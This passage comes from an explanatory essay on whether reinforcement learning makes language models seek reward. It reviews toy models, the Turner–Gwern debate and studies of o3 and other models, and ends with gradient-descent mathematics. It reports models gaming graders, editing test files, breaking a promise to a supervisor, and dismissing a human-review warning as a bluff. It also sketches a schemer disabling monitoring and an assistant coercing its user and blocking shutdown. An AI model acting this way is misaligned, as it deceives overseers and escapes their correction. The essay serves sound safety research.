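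### Changing the instructions without changing the behaviour

Developers can also train the same behaviour under different instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. Someone predicting its behaviour from the selected outputs would have got the language wrong.

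They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The arithmetic of the loss fits this. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.95, the loss on that word falls from 3.00 to 0.05, and the upward push on its logit falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches a model of the same effect. In the model, when training changes a trait under an instruction, a fraction k of that change carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose an unwanted trait starts at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and training pushes it to 1. If an instruction first raises the trait to 0.8, training adds only 0.2. If k is one half, 0.1 of that carries over, so the trait ends at 0.2 without the instruction. The drawback is that if k is small, the good traits developers want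 to teach also carry over poorly.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* reported a related result. Changing how hacking was described to models during training changed how they behaved in other settings, even though the rewarded behaviour was similar. Like the Spanish example, this counts against inferring a model's aims from the behaviour that earned reward. A model that hacks may be obeying its instructions or cheating, depending on whether they permit the hack, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two. But the result doesn't identify an aim either. A model that behaves well afterwards may have good values, or it may have learned to hack only when asked.

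### When several strategies earn the same reward

In each of these experiments, more than one kind of system could have produced the behaviour that training favoured. Researchers call this underspecification. Which kind training produces then depends on something other than the reward, such as which patterns the network learns easily or already has.

The research group Geodesic published a toy model in 2026 that shows how much the starting point can matter. A policy chooses between strategies with a softmax, as in the earlier example with left and right. Each strategy's logit then changes at the rate:

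probability of the strategy × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose one strategy solves a coding task to help the user, another solves it to get a high score, and a third fails. The first two receive a reward of 1 and the third receives 0. The first two always have the same advantage over the average reward, but the more common one gets the larger update because the policy samples it more often. Its lead then grows, which makes its next update even larger.

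Here is what happens if the policy starts by helping 6% of the time, seeking a score 4% of the time and failing otherwise. The last two columns show the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which each strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage:

| Failures | Helping, by gradient | Score-seeking, by gradient | Helping, by replicator | Score-seeking, by replicator |
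|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 59.4% | 39.6% |

Under the replicator equation, helping stays exactly one and a half times as common as score-seeking. Under the ordinary gradient, it becomes twelve times as common by the time failures fall to 1%. If the two starting shares had been swapped, score-seeking would have ended up far more common, with an identical reward curve. So even in this simple setting, gradient descent and natural selection can produce different mixtures of strategies when the same strategies are best under both.

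*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the lead always grows in this way when the steps are very small. It also shows that natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how much it changes the probabilities, gives the replicator equation exactly. Real training uses samples, which adds randomness. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began evenly split between two equally good strategies often ended up favouring one, depending on what the policy happened to try first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the effect.

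Barzdukas and colleagues then tried this with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

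A further experiment used years as the labels. The model started out trained mostly on examples of a character that answered questions up to 2024 and refused later ones, with a few examples of characters whose cut-offs were 2025 and 2026. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions corrected the model's answers for each of those years, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who kept retraining on recent tasks would have seen steady success and still been unprepared for the next year.

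The researchers put these characters into the model by hand, and none of the year characters could answer a 2027 question. The experiments therefore show that reward can select a character along with all its unrewarded habits, but not how often ordinary pretraining leaves a model with such clearly separate characters. A more capable model might also notice that the label is irrelevant to the question.

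### How long the starting point matters

The starting point has a lasting effect only when strategies earn equal reward. Geodesic also considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but could earn full reward by cheating. If cheating starts out rare, the policy learns honest work first because it samples honest work more often. Once failures are uncommon, training keeps raising reward by replacing honest work with cheating, and in this setup cheating always takes over eventually.

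In the toy formula used earlier for Christiano's argument, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a step size of 1, cheating takes about 540 updates to grow from 1% of attempts to half. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 50,000. This policy ends up where Christiano says it will, but Turner is right that a training run can stop long before then. Whose forecast is better depends on the size of the reward difference, the starting share of cheating and the length of the run.

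When training learns from a finite number of sampled attempts, a very rare strategy may never be reinforced. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in experiments with GRPO, the outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to include a success with the new action. If an action works and the policy tries it 1% of the time, about 77 of 1,000 groups of eight attempts will contain it. If the policy tries it once in 100,000 attempts, the expected number is 0.08, and training will probably strengthen only what the model already does. The experiments covered only one kind of conflict, and a formula fitted to their results failed to predict results for new model sizes.

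Developers already plan around this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that rarely admitted to not knowing an answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which declined to answer. They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and confident errors fell. Elsewhere in its training, the model practised tasks that selected for asking the user for missing information when it was useful. The model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the researchers had to add penalties to stop it.

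### An experiment that would settle more

Geodesic proposes giving models a harmless trait that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in their reasoning, and varying how often the trait appears before reinforcement learning. If the trait's frequency after training depends strongly on its frequency before, the toy model describes something real about language models.

To bear on the dispute between Turner and Christiano, the experiment would need two competing motives and a reward with a known flaw. Researchers could prepare copies of one model that differ in how often they reason about what the user asked for and about what the grader will accept. They would train all the copies with the same reward, from a grader that is wrong in, say, 2% of cases, and save each copy at several points during a long run. Then they would freeze the weights and test the copies on new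 tasks where the user's request conflicts with what the grader will accept.

If the copies still differed at the end according to how they started, developers could do a lot to choose a model's aims before reinforcement learning begins. If all of them came to follow the grader, the small errors in the reward would have mattered more than the starting point, as Christiano's argument implies. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether more capable models take more or fewer updates to start following the grader, which we can't determine from existing results.

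## Do trained language models pursue reward?

In 2023 Turner limited his claim to model-free methods, which train a system without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Gwern and other critics object that this leaves out the systems people worry about most. They argue that a system does pursue reward if it plans using a model of what earns reward. Their objection applies to language models only if language models plan this way.

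### Planning with a model of reward

AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before each move. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each new position, and the search averages these estimates for each move under consideration. If a Go move that captures three stones averages 40% and another that loses stones averages 70%, AlphaZero plays the one that loses stones. Gwern points out that programs of this type sacrifice territory when they are ahead if that makes a narrow win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

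Turner didn't accept that this makes reward AlphaZero's target. The network learned its estimates from past rewards, so he thought the whole system might pursue something that had accompanied reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern if most of the program's strength came from searching on the reward itself. Gwern replied that a long enough search reaches the end of the game, where the real result replaces the network's guess, so the search would correct a mistaken preference for captures. He compared the network to a cache, which stores earlier results to avoid computing them again.

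Gwern is right about captures, provided the search is long enough. But winning and getting the reward are the same event in Go, so no amount of search can separate them. AlphaZero's model also contains only the game. No sequence of moves in it leads to the computer memory that holds the result, so the program can keep getting better at winning without ever tampering with its reward.

AIXI, the ideal agent that Turner treats as an exception, is different because it receives its reward as part of what it observes. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Some of those explanations include the machine that sends the reward, so seizing the machine is one of the plans AIXI compares. A planner pursues the reward in its model, but it will interfere with the source of that reward only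 if the model includes the source too.

### What model-free training can produce

Gwern also argues that the claim fails for some model-free methods. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to pull the left lever every time. If someone then freezes the weights and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one. But suppose the network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and the levers are sometimes swapped during training. After a swap, this network pulls the left lever a few times without reward and then switches to the right one, even though its weights are frozen.

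A short calculation shows why it should switch. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that they have just swapped is 1 in 1,000. Each failure on the left lever is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. After four failures, the odds of a swap are 256 to 999. After five, they are 1,024 to 999, and the right lever becomes the better bet. REINFORCE can train a network to behave as if it did this calculation, although REINFORCE does not do the calculation itself.

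"Model-free" describes the update rule and doesn't settle what the trained network does. Turner counts language models as model-free because methods such as PPO train them. Gwern considers them model-based even before reinforcement learning starts, and he thinks they optimize reward. Another participant in their exchange found the distinction unclear outside classic reinforcement learning and preferred to ask which properties of a model lead to which behaviour.

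Whether a trained model pursues reward is a more useful question than which label is correct, since both can be. The updates don't plan, but the network has learned to predict much about the world, including graders. Unlike the network with the levers, a language model usually gets no record of its rewards, so it would have to use the prompt and what it already knows to infer what the grader rewards.

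Developers can also add a search process outside the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a separate program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system selects answers by reward even if the language model itself does not pursue reward.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Language models often cheat on tests, and people have asked Turner whether this proves him wrong. He answered in December 2025 that "reward hacking" has meant two different things since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. One is specification gaming, such as storing the expected answers to a test. The other is reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Reward tampering, such as overwriting the reward function, is one way to do that.

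Turner says that almost all of what people have observed is specification gaming, while his prediction was about reward optimization. He had started drafting a post conceding that his prediction was partly wrong before he remembered the difference.

Gaming and tampering are behaviors, and optimizing reward is one possible motive for them. In the leap-year task, a model might store the ten answers out of habit, because it thinks the user wants the tests to pass, or because it wants the reward. So Turner is right that gaming alone doesn't refute him, but it doesn't support him either. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to reliably test why an AI took a particular action.

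Gaming a reward can be as harmful as tampering with it. One commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The assistant could force the user to exercise under threat of death and stop anyone from switching it off, without tampering with its reward signal.

On tampering, Turner relies on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues gradually nudged Anthropic's model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. Even ten times as many cases would be well under 1%, which supports his view that models have little inclination to tamper. But further training could make tampering more common. At one in 4,000, a run with 1,000 groups of eight attempts would contain about two cases of tampering, and if they earned more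 reward, the updates would reinforce them.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought. This might seem to reveal their motives, but Turner gives four readings of a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". Each suggests a different way to check:

| Reading | What the sentence would mean | What would count in its favour |
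|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | "Reward" is shorthand for doing well | The model still does the task properly when it learns that the grader wants something else |
| Imitation | The model has read that AIs talk this way | Removing the sentence leaves the action unchanged |
| Means to an end | Reward helps the model achieve some other goal | The model loses interest in reward once it no longer serves that goal |
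| End in itself | The model values reward for its own sake | The model takes the reward even when nothing else follows from it |

Only the last is what Turner's essay argued against.

### What models write about their graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of such reasoning, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They examined checkpoints (saved copies) of the model o3 taken during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that lie outside the scenario in the prompt.

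Metagaming became more common during this training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming increased while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that the increase was not simply a result of o3 writing more.

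Successful cheating stayed very rare across the training environments even as o3 came to reason more about its graders. The researchers also looked for a malicious persona, which other experiments had found in models trained to cheat, and didn't find one.

Safety training had mixed effects. By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming in the log test had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether o3 had better reasons for its behaviour or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In another test, o3 learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

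In ordinary use such reasoning seems to be rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which examines the same o3 training, describes a simpler test. The prompt calls for one kind of number, even or odd, while a block of data beside it indicates that the grader rewards the other. The late checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It also responded to hints labelled "score" or "grade" but not to hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. It could work out a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

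The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it wrote that the threat was probably a bluff.

These results make "loose wording" an unlikely explanation for o3, since the hint changed what it did. They don't show whether o3 treats reward as a means or as an end. One commenter argued that only a model that wants reward on the task in front of it would cheat so openly, because a model with secret long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. A researcher involved in the work replied that nobody can tell, because capabilities training had given o3 little reason to look well behaved, and it might correctly expect that cheating in a toy test wouldn't lead anyone to retrain it heavily. The reply is convincing for o3, but the commenter's argument would be stronger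 for a model that had learned that people punish open cheating.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can recognise a test like this and do what it thinks the testers want to see. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the grader's wishes out of the prompt and instead fine-tunes models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what various people and programs prefer. The documents never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

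Marks and colleagues had used similar documents in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then followed those preferences. This shows that a model can act on such beliefs, but because the researchers instilled them deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model want to act on them.

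Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One copy might learn that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

They needed the opposing preference because early trials with only one preference had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal was to please users might follow the grader because it assumed users agreed with the grader.

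They checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

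They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew during training, whether the opposing side was users, the leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set those three against each other, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

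Another test involved honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and it must then break the promise to complete a coding task. The results below show how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the researchers use for coding style because percentages have little room to move near 0 and 100:

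| o3 checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted the task done didn't create the dishonesty. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty barely reduced the dishonesty, but learning that the grader demanded it nearly ended the dishonesty. A developer who tested this model while it believed the grader wanted honesty would have seen a mostly honest model.

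The safety organisation Redwood Research supplied two further models, versions of gpt-oss-120b and of another open model, Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to edit test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that edits tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned a wider sensitivity to graders as well as how to edit tests.

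The method has several weaknesses. The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no effect, the documents might be the reason. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

The results don't show reward optimization in Turner's sense, either. Højmark and colleagues count acting on the grader's wishes as reward-seeking whether the model does so for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the promise test, the model completes the coding task when it sides with a grader that wants the task done. In the style tests, working code can use either kind of quotation mark. Unlike Turner's choice between the pizza and the reward, neither kind of test requires the model to give up the task to get the reward.

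Other models provide supporting evidence. In documents that Højmark and colleagues cite, Anthropic reports internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The imitation reading can't easily explain this, because the representation affected what the model did, not just what it wrote.

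Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation organisation METR. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, offers a toy model of when training makes models more reward-seeking, as it may have done with o3. Like the toy calculation for Christiano's argument, it divides attempts into a share p in which the policy reasons about reward and the rest, in which it relies on habits suited to the task. In this model, though, practice can raise both the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts, s, and that of the others, h. Each improves faster the more often the policy makes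 that kind of attempt. Since p starts out tiny, the habits get nearly all the practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still come to dominate if s starts well above h and h improves slowly, or if s starts level with h and improves much faster.

Adding environments matters because what a model learns in one can carry over to another. Learning to work out what a grader scores highly might help in every environment, while a trick for sorting lists helps only in those that involve lists.

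A simplified version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose s stays at 0.9 while h climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 1,000 rounds of training. Reward-seeking has an average lead of 0.2, which adds up to 200 over the 1,000 rounds. With the slope from the earlier calculation, p(1 − p)(s − h), and a step size of 1, p needs a total lead of about 1/p₀ to grow from a small starting share p₀ to one half. Now suppose each round covers N environments, and any increase in p carries over fully to all of them. The total lead is then 200·N. The habits don't carry over, so they still take 1,000 rounds to catch up. Reward-seeking takes over if 200·N exceeds 1/p₀:

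| Starting share of reward-seeking | Total lead needed | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | About 50 |
| 0.001% | About 100,000 | About 500 |

With a starting share of 0.1% and only one environment, p would reach about 0.125% before the habits caught up, and stay there. Each time the starting share falls tenfold, takeover requires ten times as many environments, so the boundary is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight boundary in its fuller model too, including in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another.

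Developers usually try to fix goal misgeneralization by varying the training environments. This worked for the CoinRun agents, but no choice of training environments can separate high reward from what the grader rewards.

The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking gets more reward on average than habits do and generalizes at least as well. One commenter observed that arithmetic also generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training might mostly strengthen general skills like arithmetic. The commenter also wanted the model to account for how hard a skill is to learn. If reasoning about the grader helps only a policy that already has the ordinary skill, practicing that skill further may be an easier way to raise reward.

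The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the sharp division into two kinds of attempt. It proposes experiments on language models in which researchers would set the starting share by fine-tuning and then train in one environment or several. The model predicts that a lower starting share would be enough when there are more environments. The o3 results are broadly consistent with the model, but a single training run can't show whether the variety of environments was the cause.

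### Same behaviour in training, different behaviour later

In his post clarifying the behavioral selection model, Alex Mallen names three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest score in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, schemers collect it to gain power for another goal, and kludges have narrow drives that happened to fit the training tasks. All three might cheat on the same coding tests, but Mallen argues that the distinction matters because they would act differently after training.

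Suppose each model is now looking after a company's computers overnight. Nobody is grading its work, and it has a password that can switch off the software monitoring it.

| Kind of model | What it might do with the password |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Nothing, unless it expects someone to score the night's work, in which case it might alter the records the score depends on |
| Schemer | Switch off the monitoring if it expects to get away with it |
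| Kludge | Nothing it didn't practise in training, though it may still cheat on tests out of habit |

Mallen expects schemers to try to disable oversight or to influence the values of future AI systems. He also considers a consistent reward-seeker dangerous, because it would find new ways to get reward as it became more capable. A kludge is less likely to carry out a plan unlike anything in its training. He adds that once AI systems have better memory and can pass ideas to one another, their motives may keep changing after training, as human values do through culture.

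Some evidence from everyday use suggests that trained models are kludges. One frequent user of Claude Fable 5 reports that the model can explain exactly why one of its stylistic habits annoys him but still can't stop. A model that was trying to please him, or even to satisfy a judge who cared whether he was pleased, should adapt. The same user accepts that these models pursue scores flexibly when a task looks like a graded exercise. This fits with the work of Højmark and colleagues, who treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A single model could behave as a fitness-seeker on a coding test and as a kludge in conversation.

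### Turner's two forecasts

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. In December 2025 he made two forecasts and said what would prove them wrong.

The first fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

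- When it has a clear choice, it takes reward without the task done over the task done without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- It learned to do so through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward and without fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

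The second forecast fails only if the first fails and evidence also shows that the model wasn't just copying what people write about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI, showing that the result persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or tracing the result to reinforcement learning alone.

This explanation is one of Turner's reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Pretrained models read that clever AIs always try to get reward, and they may behave that way once they believe they are clever AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to, although that wouldn't count against his forecasts. His remaining reason is that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement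 learning begins.

None of these results meets all the conditions of the first forecast. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, but breaking it completed the task. In the number test, o3 gave up the instructed answer when given a hint of reward, but this was a single toy task and o3 didn't interfere with the grader. Redwood Research's models come closest to meeting the condition about influencing the reward signal, because they edited the tests that determined their reward. However, Højmark and colleagues measured whose coding style those models followed and didn't measure whether they would choose reward over a finished task.

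Critics could reasonably remain unconvinced even if the first forecast holds. Turner says that reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering. A model that did this on every task would still not meet his condition about influencing the reward signal. A schemer might also decline the reward if it suspected a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

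Researchers could make the test harder to recognise by using documents to teach two copies of a model opposite things about the grader and the user. One copy would learn that the grader rewards an unfinished program and that the user wants a finished one, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy regularly left its programs unfinished and the second didn't, the result would be much closer to what Turner said wouldn't happen.

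The second forecast matters more to developers than to someone who only wants to know whether a system is dangerous, since a reward optimizer could do the same harm however it arose. If stories about AI were the cause, developers could filter them out of the pretraining text, but if reinforcement learning alone were enough to produce a reward optimizer, they would have to change how they train.

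## Does gradient descent itself behave like an agent?

A trained network's goals are hard to establish, but anyone can read the procedure that trained it and compare it with an agent that wanted low loss. Such an agent would accept a temporary rise in loss to reach a lower loss later. It would be indifferent between solutions with the same loss, and in reinforcement learning it would look for experience that might lead to more reward. Gradient descent differs from this agent in all three respects, though some of the differences matter less in practice than in theory.

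### A shallow valley and a deep one

Consider a network with a single weight w and this loss:

L(w) = 3w⁴ − 28w³ + 84w² − 96w + 64

The loss is 64 at w = 0 and falls to 27 at w = 1, the bottom of a shallow valley. It rises to 32 at w = 2, then falls to 0 at w = 4, the bottom of a deeper valley.

With a step size of 0.01 and a start at 0, the slope is −96, so the first step takes the weight to 0.96 and the loss to 27.03. The weight then rises gradually to 1, where the slope is zero. An agent that knew the curve would accept a rise of 5 in the loss to reach the fall of 32 beyond it. An agent that didn't know the curve might try some distant values of w and remember the best one. Gradient descent keeps no such record, and the weight stays at 1 however long training continues, because a zero slope gives a zero update.

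Longer steps from the same starting point lead elsewhere:

| Step size | Where the weight ends up | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 27 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 27 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.03 | Bounces between about 3.70 and 4.20 | 2.7 and 1.5 |
| 0.05 | Flies out of both valleys | Grows without limit |

At a learning rate of 0.025, the first step lands at 2.4, past the hump. Only the slope at 0 determines the length of that step, so the weight would land in the same place even if the valley beyond were worse, and the jump is not evidence of foresight.

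The contrast is weaker in practical training. Engineers estimate the slope from a random batch of data, so the weight moves even where the average slope is zero. It has to climb 5 to leave the shallow valley and 32 to leave the deep one, so these random moves will usually carry it into the deep valley more often than out of it. Many optimizers also use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. With a step size of 0.01 and a fraction of 0.7, the weight coasts over the hump and settles at 4. With a fraction of 0.5, it gets as far as 1.65 and rolls back.

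A real network also has far more directions to move in, so there may be a way around a hump that blocks one weight. If each of 20 independent directions were as likely to curve down as up, only about one in a million points with zero slope would be a valley in all of them. Real directions aren't independent, but measurements suggest that networks in training seldom sit at the bottom of a valley. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined language models with up to 787 million weights during pretraining. They always found directions in which the loss curved downwards, though much more weakly than it curved upwards in the sharpest direction. The two-valley example therefore shows what the rule can't do, but it is a poor guide to how often large networks get stuck.

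### The loss that finite steps follow

Large networks usually have many weight settings that fit the training data equally well. Saying that gradient descent "wants low loss" doesn't explain why training reaches one of these settings rather than another, which depends partly on the step size.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path that infinitely small steps would trace. A smooth path keeps adjusting its direction as the slope changes, while a finite step uses the slope at its starting point all the way. Barrett and Dherin showed that finite steps stay closer to the smooth path of a different loss:

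modified loss = L + (step size / 4) × (squared length of the gradient)

For a step size h, one step of gradient descent differs from the smooth path of L by roughly (h²/2) × curvature × slope, and the extra term in the modified loss shifts the smooth path by that amount. In the earlier example with loss (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, the modified loss is 1.1 × (w − 3)². Starting from 0, one step of gradient descent reaches 0.6. In the same time, the smooth path of the original loss reaches 0.544, and that of the modified loss reaches 0.592.

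With one weight, the extra term only changes the speed. With two, it can change the destination. Barrett and Dherin used a tiny model that multiplies two weights, a and b, to match a target. If the target is 1, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, which is zero for 2 and 0.5, for 1 and 1, and for endless other pairs. Here is where gradient descent ends up from a = 2 and b = 0:

| Step size | Final a | Final b | a² + b² |
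|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 4.14 |
| 0.45 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 3.18 |

All three runs reach zero loss. The runs with larger steps end with smaller weights, at a point where the loss is flatter, because in this model a² + b² also measures how sharply the loss curves at the solution. The modified loss predicts the direction of this change, but the two larger step sizes are too big for it to predict the amount well.

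Barrett and Dherin found the same tendency in image classifiers, where larger steps went with flatter solutions and better accuracy on new images. To check whether the extra term could be responsible, they added it to the loss and trained with small steps, and accuracy on new images improved there too.

The effect isn't foresight. The extra term is zero wherever the slope is zero, so the valley at w = 1 is still a valley under the modified loss, and Barrett and Dherin say that the effect doesn't help gradient descent escape from local minima. The training code also contains no penalty on steep slopes. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a full-batch step matches the update rule exactly, so the penalty appears only when the step is compared with the imaginary smooth path. When training uses random batches, the corresponding penalty at each step applies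 to the gradient of the current batch, according to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023).

### The edge of stability

The modified loss relies on fairly small steps, but engineers often train with steps long enough to make the weights bounce. On a loss with constant curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − (step size × S). If S is greater than 2 divided by the step size, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the bouncing grows. The loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so its limit is a step size of 1, the same step size that made the weight jump between 0 and 6 forever.

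In a network with many weights, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, called the sharpness, plays this role. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured it while training networks on all their data at once. It usually rose until it reached 2 divided by the step size. For one network trained on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, that limit was 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the weights bounced more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. If the curvature were constant, training should in theory have diverged. Instead the sharpness stayed near 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over the long run.

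Engineers could avoid the bouncing by using smaller steps, but training would take longer. In one comparison, training the network took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay stable and 1,000 with a larger one. For another network, the sharpness along the smooth path rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable step size would have to be below 0.0009.

Alex Damian and colleagues later explained why these runs survive. The weights can be pictured as bouncing from wall to wall in a long valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other. On both walls, the downhill direction points mostly across the valley and slightly towards the wider end. The steps across cancel out, but the slight movements towards the wide end add up. Doubling the width of the bounce quadruples that movement. Too much sharpness therefore causes wider bounces, which reduce the sharpness, and the lower sharpness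 makes the bounces smaller again.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the bouncing to describe the path underneath, which they call the central flow:

rate of change of the weights = −step size × (gradient of L + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

Here σ² is the average squared width of the bounce. While the sharpness is below its limit, σ² is zero and the weights follow the smooth path of L. At the limit, σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising further. In experiments on several kinds of network, this equation predicted both the long-run path and the size of the bounces. The equation also separates two effects of the step size, which sets both how fast the weights move and which regions they can enter. Barrett and Dherin's extra term gave only a slight improvement while training was stable,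 and it failed at the edge of stability.

The derivation is informal, covers training on all the data at once, and becomes less accurate at very large step sizes. Later work has extended it. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, cover optimizers that developers actually use, including Adam and AdamW. They derive the central flow and a related model from a function of two successive positions, w and w′:

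L(w) + L(w′) − (w − w′)² / (2 × step size)

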